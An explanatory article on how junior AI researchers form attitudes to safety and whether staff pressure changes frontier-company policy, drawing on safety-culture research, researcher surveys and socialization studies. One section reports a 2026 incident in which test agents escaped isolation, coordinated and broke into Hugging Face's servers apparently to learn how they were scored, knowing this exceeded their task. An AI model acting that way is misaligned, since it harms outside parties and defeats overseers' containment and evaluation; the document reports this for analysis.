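# How Junior AI Researchers Form Attitudes to Safety, and Whether Staff Can Change Company Policy

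## Safety culture, exit, voice and collective action: the basic ideas

Junior researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are students, fellows, interns and employees in roughly their first five years of research work, with no authority over staff or budgets. Some work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Two questions about junior researchers are often treated as one. The first is how newcomers to the field come to treat some risks as serious and others as acceptable, and whether a famous institution alters their judgement. The second is whether staff who object, resign or organise change what a company does about safety.

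How much employees worry about safety and how much power they have over company policy can vary independently. A company may employ hundreds of people who fear what they are building but cannot change a release date. It may also depend on a dozen engineers who could stop a project by leaving but see nothing wrong with it. So a survey that finds widespread worry is not evidence that the worry affects policy, and a successful protest is weak evidence of what the typical employee believes. However, protest can alter attitudes within a company when the strongest objectors leave, because average opinion among the remaining staff shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. Social scientists call this effect selection.

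### Culture, climate and policy

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl reactor accident, and other writers took it up before its meaning was settled. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve, "as an overriding priority". The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is no longer limited to nuclear plants and covers protection and safety in general.

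That definition describes an ideal. Taken literally, it implies that a reckless organisation has no safety culture, which makes organisations hard to compare. A neutral definition is more useful for AI companies. In this sense, safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. Every organisation has one, good or bad, and it becomes visible mainly when such conflicts arise.

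The IAEA group divided safety culture into a framework, which is management's responsibility, and individuals' response to it. The framework includes clear lines of authority, enough experienced staff to work without haste, and incentives that do not reward output alone. The group warned against punishing errors in ways that lead people to hide them. It also wanted organisations to consider attitudes to safety when they hire and promote, which is a deliberate form of selection. To find out how individuals respond, it proposed asking whether they follow procedures when a quicker method exists and whether their peers respect a careful colleague. The group expected every organisation to respond to such a list by saying, "But this is what we do already".

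Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and easier to measure. It is what staff say, when surveyed at a given time, about how much their organisation values safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the concept in a 1980 study in which workers at 20 industrial organisations in Israel answered a 40-item questionnaire. Workers in the same organisation tended to agree with one another, and organisations with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Zohar defined climate as a summary of the overall perceptions that employees share about their work environments. According to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a study of the Indonesian construction industry, Zohar was arguing against managers who blamed workers for poor safety.

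Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, distinguish safety climate, which is how employees describe their workplace's treatment of safety, from employees' own feelings about risk. The difference matters for any survey of AI researchers, because a researcher can be terrified of advanced AI and still report that her employer handles it responsibly. They describe a climate survey as a snapshot of the surface of a culture, whose deeper assumptions are harder to evaluate consciously. They also point out that numerous studies of "safety culture" used climate questionnaires. A company confuses the two in the same way if it offers a good staff survey as proof of its culture.

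Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that safety climate differed meaningfully between groups in the same organisation, and traced the differences to supervisors' discretion. The organisation's overall climate affected safety behaviour only through the group's climate. If AI laboratories work similarly, a new researcher's team leader influences their daily conduct more than the chief executive does.

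A safety policy is the document in which a company sets out its commitments and rules on safety. The IAEA group expected a nuclear operator's policy to put safety above production and project schedules when they conflict, but any company can write this in its policy, whether or not its staff believe it.

An invented case shows how policy, climate and culture can differ. A company's policy forbids releasing any model before the testing team has approved it. In the annual survey, four in five employees agree that management puts safety first, but only a third of the testing team do. Then a rival announces a launch, management cuts three weeks of tests to four days, and the team approves the model. The policy is strict and nobody has broken it. The climate is good on average but poor among the people who know most about testing. The culture favours the schedule over safety, at least in the one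 week when the two conflicted.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The testers in that company could resign or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), starting from firms whose products get worse. A dissatisfied customer can stop buying, which Hirschman called exit, or press the firm to improve, which he called voice. Employees and members of organisations have the same two options.

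Managers notice exit when sales or headcount fall, and they may then find the cause. Exit can be a powerful signal, but it is imprecise, because people who leave usually have no interest in fixing what they left. If a company loses eight researchers in one spring, managers can attribute the departures to pay or to a rival's recruiters. People who use voice explain what is wrong, for example that tests were too short or that someone left a result out of the report. But speaking up takes time and sometimes ends the speaker's career, and managers can listen politely and do nothing.

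Hirschman argued that easy exit can make managers less alert to decline. The people who notice a decline first and mind it most are often the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go, and their complaints would have been the most effective. In his starting example, the Nigerian railways, the most demanding customers moved their freight to the roads, state funding cushioned the loss of revenue, and the railways went on running badly. Public schools face a similar problem when the most demanding parents choose private ones. At an AI company, the equivalent is an employee with doubts and several outside offers who resigns and so misses the next internal argument. Yet the possibility of exit also strengthens voice, since a manager has more reason to heed someone who could credibly leave, so voice works best where people can leave but are slow to do so.

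In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty, or attachment to an organisation, keeps members from leaving as soon as they otherwise would, and gives them both time and a motive to try to improve it. It can also lead them to stay silent. Hirschman thought that people who had gone through a lot to join would be slow to admit that the organisation was deteriorating, but might fight harder once they did. He also described how officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War acquired an accepted role as in-house dissenters, so their colleagues could predict their objections and discount them.

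One part of Hirschman's theory is especially relevant to dangerous technology. Unlike a customer who escapes a bad product by changing brands, someone who resigns from an organisation whose failures would harm everybody is still exposed to those failures. Hirschman argued that such a person may reasonably stay longer, for fear that things will get worse without them, or may leave and keep pushing for change from outside.

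Collective action is voice or exit that several employees coordinate. A petition is collective voice. A joint threat to resign is also voice, since nobody has left yet, but its force comes from the possibility of exit. Acting together helps because a company can replace or punish one engineer far more easily than a whole department. Collective action is hard to start because each person would rather sign after hundreds of others have than sign first.

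Whistleblowing is also a kind of voice. It means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, such as the board or a regulator. An engineer who only complains to a friend is not a whistleblower, because the friend is not in a position to act. A single act can also combine exit and voice. The Irish Times reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026 and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

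### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of the staff activity at AI companies in the second half of 2026 followed a failure of containment, meaning the physical, technical or procedural barriers that keep a dangerous organism or AI system from affecting the outside world. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It ran them as tens of thousands of agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another from 8 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its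 servers on 11 July. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, whereas early press coverage had described an attempt to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI tools that they called often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did but provides almost no evidence about decisions by OpenAI's management.

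The break-in also exposed a weakness in written policy. OpenAI had pledged that if a model reached "critical", the highest risk tier in its safety rules, it would pause development until it could build better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have met that threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A pledge of this form lets the company decide whether it must pause, even though pausing would set it back.

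Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast, according to nine people whose accounts appeared in The Irish Times. These accounts are only weak evidence of what staff in general thought, because nobody surveyed a sample of employees, and people who talk to reporters may well be more worried than their colleagues.

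### The influence test

Whether such talk alters anything is a separate matter, and dates alone cannot settle it. The influence test consists of five questions to put to each case of staff pressure:

1. What did staff ask for?
2. What leverage did they have?
3. What changed?
4. How long did the change last?
5. What else could explain it?

The request matters because a company can easily grant a vague one. If staff demand that it take safety seriously, for example, it can answer that it already does. Leverage is whatever the company would lose by refusing, such as staff with skills it cannot quickly replace, its reputation or a court case. Duration matters because the company may abandon a promise made in the week of a scandal when it next launches a product.

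Changes at a company come in four kinds, which differ greatly in cost. The company can make a public statement, such as an essay by its chief executive on the need for caution. This costs little and binds nobody. It can adopt a written rule, such as one requiring outsiders to test each model before release. The rule binds until someone rewrites it, provided that someone enforces it. The company can also move people, money or computing power to safety work. This is harder to fake, though outsiders seldom see the figures. Finally, it can take an action, such as dropping a contract or stopping a training run. Actions are usually the easiest to verify and the most expensive, but they can be isolated events, and a company that drops one contract may sign a similar one a year later.

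The hardest part of attributing a policy change to staff is ruling out other explanations. The event that alarmed the staff may have alarmed management too. Managers may have already planned the change, or a regulator or large customer may have insisted on it. For example, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model and restricted access to it after the Hugging Face break-in. In the same month, more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a petition for government help with pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems are developed. OpenAI linked the shutdown to the break-in, and the petition, as Nolan noted, did not ask any company to slow down at that point, so the timing alone is not good evidence that the two were connected.

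The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. The Irish Times described staff urging executives to pause development in the days after it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. The timing suggests influence, but Amodei had already signed the July petition, and the break-in had given executives their own reason for concern. The resignation may have hastened Amodei's essay without changing his mind. Both men responded with statements rather than changes to company policy.

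Better evidence would come from internal records in which managers cite the objection, or from a change that matches some unusual detail of what staff requested. A comparison can also help if a similar company faced the same outside events, had no protest and changed nothing. Such evidence is scarce, and without it people can overestimate or underestimate staff influence. For example, managers who expect an outcry sometimes drop a plan before anyone hears of it, so there is no protest or visible change to count.

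## What AI researchers believe about risk, by experience and workplace

A large minority of AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and most want more work on safety. It is much less clear whether junior researchers worry more or less than senior ones. The largest surveys sampled authors of conference papers, who range from graduate students to lab heads, and the researchers who ran them did not publish answers about catastrophe by career stage.

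### Conference authors in 2019 and 2023

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). 68% said AI safety should have more priority than it did at the time. In a similar survey in 2016, 47% said so, but the definition of AI safety changed between the two surveys, so some of the rise may be due to the wording. The 2019 survey described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so respondents could want more of it because current systems are unreliable, without believing that AI could kill anyone.

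For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who had published in six leading venues. In October 2023 they offered each a $50 reward and kept the invitation vague so that the topic would not influence who took part. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. Random subsets of respondents saw different wordings of a question about catastrophe. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Another 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so the second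 probability can't be higher than the first. The 5% figure, which journalists often quote, is therefore quite sensitive to phrasing.

Workplace made little difference, with a median of 5% in both academia and industry. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. As Grace and colleagues point out, this may be because worried people choose to think about the subject more. (The paper also has a table in which 71% of those who had thought most put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. That table is probably wrong, since the next one gives the same group a median of 5% for the same outcome.)

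Grace and colleagues asked how long people had worked in their area of AI. The median was five years, so roughly half the respondents were fairly new to it. But the paper compares newcomers with veterans only on when they expect machines to outperform humans at every task, and finds no significant difference. It does not compare their views on extinction risk.

Both surveys are now old, but the 2023 one offers a hint about how researchers respond to events. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median extinction estimate stayed at 5%. Researchers as a group came to expect powerful AI much sooner without coming to think it more dangerous, although only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey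 again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

### Field's survey: tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Most of the pool were NeurIPS authors, but it also included about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project.

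Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found two clusters of beliefs. The "controllable tool" beliefs are that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" beliefs are that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who leaned towards the tool view also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

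These are clusters of statements, and they don't show that researchers divide into two camps. Before the reading exercise, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, one from each cluster.

The average ratings by workplace were:

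| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

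Industry staff were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Engineers may well value safety work because it makes products work as intended, and Zhang and colleagues defined safety work broadly enough to include that.

The safety column probably describes only seven people, most of them from a single fellowship. Every average in that column is a multiple of one-seventh, although Field gives the group's share as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 participants. The industry averages fit a group of 14. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is probably real because it is so large, but the small differences between academics and industry staff could easily be chance.

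Field's most quoted finding is that the least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. In the body of the paper, 21% of participants knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but the results in the body show that at least 37% had.

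The link between familiarity and concern is also modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the concept, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. However, only about 25 participants knew it, so 15% is around four people.

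Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. It is just as plausible that some people don't read the research because they already think the danger is imaginary. The safety researchers were both well read and worried, so they alone would produce some correlation between reading and worry.

Field's reading experiment could in principle have distinguished between these explanations. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment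 could have detected only a large shift. The result is decent evidence that five minutes of reading does not persuade many sceptics, but it has little bearing on the effect of spending two years among worried colleagues.

### More recent surveys

Newer surveys are difficult to compare with the 2023 figures because they put different questions to different kinds of people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, answering in several rounds and able to revise their answers between them. The experts thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. Financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than the one for Grace's median of 5%, so the higher estimates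 don't necessarily mean these experts were more pessimistic.

The choice of sample can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The wording and answer format differed slightly from Grace's, and more than two years had passed, but the median was probably high mainly because people who attend an event about AI risk are already worried about it. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive about the technology than the American public. Among the experts, men were more optimistic than women, so the share of women in a sample can also shift its average. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 91% of respondents were men.

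The closest thing to a sample of junior researchers is the group who took part in an AI forecasting exercise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, admitting some oversimplification, as "junior AI professionals" who expect machines to outperform humans at every task by 2040. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In Grace's survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance when asked a similar question. The difference is weak evidence that youth or inexperience makes people worry, because such views are common in the AI safety community, as Epoch AI notes, and people who enter AI forecasting contests are likely to have unusual views at any age.

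### Anthropic's staff and the question of seniority

None of these surveys sampled the staff of a frontier AI company. Anthropic surveyed its own employees in August 2026 and published the results that October as *The AI Expectations Gap*. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees responded, and the polling firm Morning Consult put similar questions to 10,980 US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, adds that most staff expected US unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030.

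Anthropic's staff may expect faster progress than the public because they know more, since they often get to try models before release. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that this can't fully explain the gap, because staff and public would then also disagree about what AI can do today. Yet about a quarter of each group thought a current system could carry out and publish a scientific study like a qualified professional. This is a good point, but it doesn't rule out the explanation, because someone who has watched several unreleased models arrive has learned mainly about the speed of progress, which is where the two groups differ. Occupation explains little of the gap. American workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and regular AI users among them 40%, while Anthropic's staff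 expected 75%. Staff also have a financial interest in believing that their product will transform the economy.

The questions that news outlets reported were about capabilities, work and the economy. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery may welcome it or fear it, so the answers are weak evidence of how many employees fear a catastrophe. The published accounts also do not break the answers down by rank.

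The one direct statement about rank comes from Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Responding in a personal capacity to Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company in September 2026, Marks said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them and raced ahead anyway.

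Marks's claim deserves some weight because a team leader talks to people at many levels, but it is an insider's observation, not a measurement. Marks works on safety and presumably hears more from senior people who also work on it. Senior staff may also feel freer than new hires to admit the same fear. "Senior" could mean older, higher in rank or longer at the company.

### Why a single survey cannot explain the pattern

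If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, there are several possible reasons. They might have seen alarming results that juniors haven't (evidence). They might have absorbed the views of the people around them while learning the norms of their workplace (socialization). Or worried people might be more likely to stay and win promotion (selection). A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

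Differences in who leaves a company can substantially change the share of its staff who worry about catastrophic risk, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical company with 100 recruits, 40 are worried and 60 are not. Over three years, half of the worried recruits (20) and a sixth of the others (10) leave. Of the 70 who remain, 20 are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 40% to 29%. The share would also be 29% if all 100 had stayed and 11 of the worried recruits had changed their minds, whether because colleagues persuaded them or because they read reassuring test results.

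Selection can also produce the pattern Marks described. If 40 of 100 recruits are worried, and only a quarter of them leave because the rest think the company needs them, 30 worried people remain. If half of the 60 unworried recruits leave for better pay, 30 of them remain too. The worried share has risen from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind, but a visitor might conclude that experience made people more worried.

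Changes in hiring similarly affect company-wide averages. According to The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*, a Russian account of an internal Anthropic report, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires within about a year, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. If 50% of senior staff and 30% of juniors were worried, that shift would raise the share of all technical staff who were worried only from about 46% to 47%. A large jump in worry at Anthropic over that year would therefore need another explanation.

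To separate the three causes, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years. They would need to survey recruits before their first day, because a questionnaire six months in would already reflect some socialization. They would have to repeat the same questions in the same words and keep surveying people who leave, since they are the missing part of the calculation above. They would also need to record each person's team, manager, rank, shares in the company and access to unreleased models. The timing of changes would offer clues. If evidence drives opinion, new and old staff should shift together after an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which reaches everyone at once. If socialization drives it, people should drift gradually towards the views of their own team. A comparison group would also help, ideally people who had an offer from the company and went elsewhere.

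Much of this is feasible. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier staff questionnaire about the use of AI, asked for years of experience, team, start date and number of direct reports. It also began by asking for the employee's name. Staff may not want to tell their employer, under their own names, that they think the company is dangerous, so an outside body would have to hold the answers. Zhang and colleagues called for studies that track researchers' attitudes over time, and one panel of AI experts already answers repeated questions, though it was set up for forecasting. Survey wording is easy to get wrong, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, shows. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been rapid, but first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of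 rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected.

### From stated intentions to conduct

Even an accurate record of researchers' beliefs would not show what they are willing to do about them. The best-known figures on this come from the 2019 survey, in which Zhang and colleagues asked about work on lethal autonomous weapons, a year after Google employees had petitioned against a Pentagon project. When respondents who opposed such work were asked what they would do if their own organisation took it up, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves and 42% said they would "resign or threaten to resign". Those who would resign or threaten to do so made up 31% of all respondents, and 25% of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online.

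There are several reasons to expect fewer resignations than that. The option covered both resigning and threatening to resign, and a threat can be withdrawn without losing a salary. The question was hypothetical, and saying they object to weapons makes people look good. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, where employers are fairly unlikely to move suddenly into weapons. Finally, 83% of the people contacted did not reply. If none of them would have resigned or threatened to, the true share among everyone contacted would be about 5%. That assumption is extreme, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of serious response bias, but the calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on what non-respondents would have said.

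Nobody has followed up with the respondents, so the survey can't show how many of those who said they would act did so. The events of 2026 don't show this either. By Nolan's account, far more employees signed the July petition than have publicly resigned, but the signatories had not promised to leave. A better survey would ask about recent actions that involved personal sacrifice or risk, such as turning down a project, objecting in writing or applying for another job because of safety. Questions about the future would need to name a specific event that might prompt respondents to act, and ask separately whether they would threaten to leave and whether they would leave. The researchers would then have to survey them again after the event.

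## How newcomers learn which risks are acceptable

New staff learn which risks are acceptable at work mainly from their supervisor and immediate colleagues, and much less from the written policy. The evidence for this is fairly good for factories and building sites. There is less of it for university laboratories, and for AI companies it is almost all testimony.

### From first expectations to habit

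Socialization, or learning a workplace's norms, begins before the first day of work. In the 1960s the psychologist Edgar Schein followed several classes of MIT business graduates into their first jobs. He described what became of their values in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, an essay for MIT Sloan Management Review. Recruits arrive with a guess about what the employer values, and the first weeks confirm it if it is right. If it is wrong, something has to shake their confidence before they can learn what the employer does value. Schein called such events "upending experiences".

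A manager at an engineering company handed each new engineer a circuit that broke several textbook rules and asked whether it would work. The engineer usually said it couldn't. The manager then switched it on and explained that the company had been selling it for years without complaint. None of the recruits could say why it worked, and they came back eager to learn. The lesson was fair, but a newcomer who sees an experienced colleague break a rule safely can't easily tell whether the rule was unnecessary or the colleague was lucky.

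Over the following months, recruits watch what their bosses and longer-serving peers do, and notice what brings praise or trouble. Peers pass on what nobody writes down, such as how the boss really wants things done. If the immediate group's values differ from the company's, recruits pick up the group's first. For example, one graduate joined a cost-cutting team and his colleagues showed him how to pad his expenses.

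While researching a product, another of Schein's graduates discovered that an additive approved by the US Food and Drug Administration might harm consumers. His boss urged him to forget it. The boss said that the additive was the regulator's problem, and that a company that worried about such things might have to raise its prices and would struggle to compete. Without claiming that the additive was safe, the boss taught the graduate that judging its safety was someone else's job.

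Most of the graduates kept their ethical standards through the first year, even when the people around them had lower ones. Their standards changed later, often after a promotion, when they faced the pressures their bosses had faced, so a survey of first-year staff would have missed the change. One said that his standards "changed so gradually over the first five years of work that I hardly noticed".

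Schein's essay also contains evidence that socialization can be undone. Mid-career managers who spent a year at MIT moved towards the faculty's opinions, but had largely moved back within a year of graduating. By the time he wrote, 73% of the class of 1962 had quit their first employer. Schein thought that most were unwilling to adopt the values of the companies they had joined, though ambitious graduates also leave for better pay. If he was right, the people who stayed were those who minded the company's values least, so selection and socialization both moved the average employee's values towards the company's. His evidence comes from one business school, and he chose the anecdotes to illustrate a theory he already held.

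In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (working paper 1977, final version 1979), Van Maanen and Schein examined how an employer's methods of socialising newcomers affect the outcome, and described six choices. An organisation can train newcomers as a group or singly, apart from regular staff or among them, through steps in a set order or in any order, and on a fixed or open timetable. It can give them an experienced predecessor to copy or leave them to work the job out. It can also affirm the identity they arrive with or try to strip it away, as a military academy does.

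Later researchers grouped the more structured options as "institutionalized" socialization. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those who had a structured induction reported less stress, more commitment, less intention to quit and fewer attempts to change how their job was done. These are self-reports, and people who dislike changing things may prefer employers with structured inductions. If the finding is right, a structured programme can pass on careful habits efficiently, but it would pass on careless ones just as well, and newcomers would be less inclined to question them.

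### What supervisors and co-workers do to safety

Industrial researchers have tried to measure parts of how newcomers learn which risks are acceptable. According to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, safety climate influences conduct because employees learn from it which behaviour the workplace expects and rewards. If output comes before safety, employees prioritise output.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis that separated studies by whether the climate survey or the injuries came first. When researchers surveyed a group or organisation and then counted later injuries, the correlation was −0.24, so a better safety climate went with fewer injuries. When the injuries came first, the correlation was −0.29. The two figures are too close to say with confidence which relationship is stronger.

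A correlation of −0.24 is modest, and climate would account for about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups. Results varied widely between studies, with estimated true correlations ranging from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries. The most dependable predictor was whether staff thought management was committed to safety, with a correlation of −0.30. Climate surveys predicted injuries less well over longer periods.

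The second figure, −0.29, suggests that people revise their opinion of their employer after someone gets hurt. If so, an AI company that has had no serious accident will tend to score well on staff surveys, whether it has been careful or lucky.

Besides injuries, leaders affect how much workers do for safety beyond what the rules require. *The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) pooled 35 samples of workers and found that leaders who inspired their staff had the largest effect, leaders who relied on rewards and correction had a smaller one, and passive leaders had none. Part of the effect came through safety climate, which fits Zohar and Luria's earlier finding that the organisation's climate reaches workers through their own group.

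*The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* argues that co-workers are persuasive models because they have the same status as the newcomer and face the same conflict between the rules and the schedule. It defines a safety violation as deliberately breaking a rule to get the job done, without meaning to cause damage. Most rule-breaking in research also fits this definition. In *The Risk-Taking Propensity of Construction Workers*, a safety officer in Hong Kong recalled injured workers explaining that they had done what the rest of their group was doing.

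*Understanding the Social Contagion Effect of Safety Violations within a Construction Crew* turns this into a simulation. Each worker keeps a running estimate of how much danger the crew tolerates and updates it from what colleagues do:

$$T_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)T_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}H_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the worker's current estimate, $H_t$ is the average hazard that colleagues currently accept, and $m$ is the length of the worker's memory. Suppose $m$ is 10 and a newcomer assumes that colleagues accept a hazard of 2 on a ten-point scale, when they actually accept 6. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the newcomer's estimate reaches about 4.6 after ten rounds and 5.5 after twenty. No single step is larger than 0.4, so none feels like a change of mind. The formula is an assumption of the model, not evidence that real workers learn at this rate, but it shows how a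 large shift can happen without anybody deciding on it.

New workers can also behave unsafely, however. *Factors associated with unsafe work behaviours in an Iranian petrochemical company* links unsafe work to poor safety induction, which leaves recruits unaware of the precautions the job needs. Experienced workers there noticed danger in unfamiliar tasks but underestimated it in the ones they did every day.

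### University laboratories

A university laboratory is more like an AI company than a building site is. The work is new, juniors do most of it by hand, and the head of the laboratory has great power over their careers. In December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns while handling a chemical that ignites in air. She had worked in the chemistry laboratory for under three months and was not wearing a lab coat. State inspectors fined the university over her training and protective clothing, among other things.

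UCLA then founded a centre for laboratory safety, which helped run an international survey of scientists in 2012. Nature reported the early results in January 2013, in *Safety survey reveals lab risks*. Of the roughly 2,400 scientists who responded, 86% believed their laboratory was safe to work in. Just under half had been injured in a laboratory, with injuries ranging from animal bites to chemical inhalation. Many said they often worked alone or had too little training on the particular hazards they handled. More than a quarter of junior researchers had had an injury they did not report to their supervisor.

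The 86% and the injury figure can both be right, since a scientist may not think that a mouse bite makes a laboratory dangerous. The unreported injuries are more worrying. A head of laboratory who never hears about them will sincerely believe that the place is safer than it is, and will pass that belief on to the next recruit. Factories have the same problem. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline. (Why people keep quiet at work is a large subject of its own.)

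The survey is less reliable for comparing senior and junior scientists, because seniors have had more years in which to get hurt and juniors spend more hours at the bench. A fair comparison would need injuries per hour of hands-on work. Scientists who had a bad experience may also have been more likely to respond. An important difference from AI is that a chemist who burns her hand knows it at once, while a researcher whose AI agent has broken out of a test may not find out for weeks.

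### How newcomers to AI meet ideas about risk

Many people who work on AI safety absorbed ideas about risk before any company hired them. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, examines how this happens. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows web forums about the future of AI, and goes on to build language models at a technology company.

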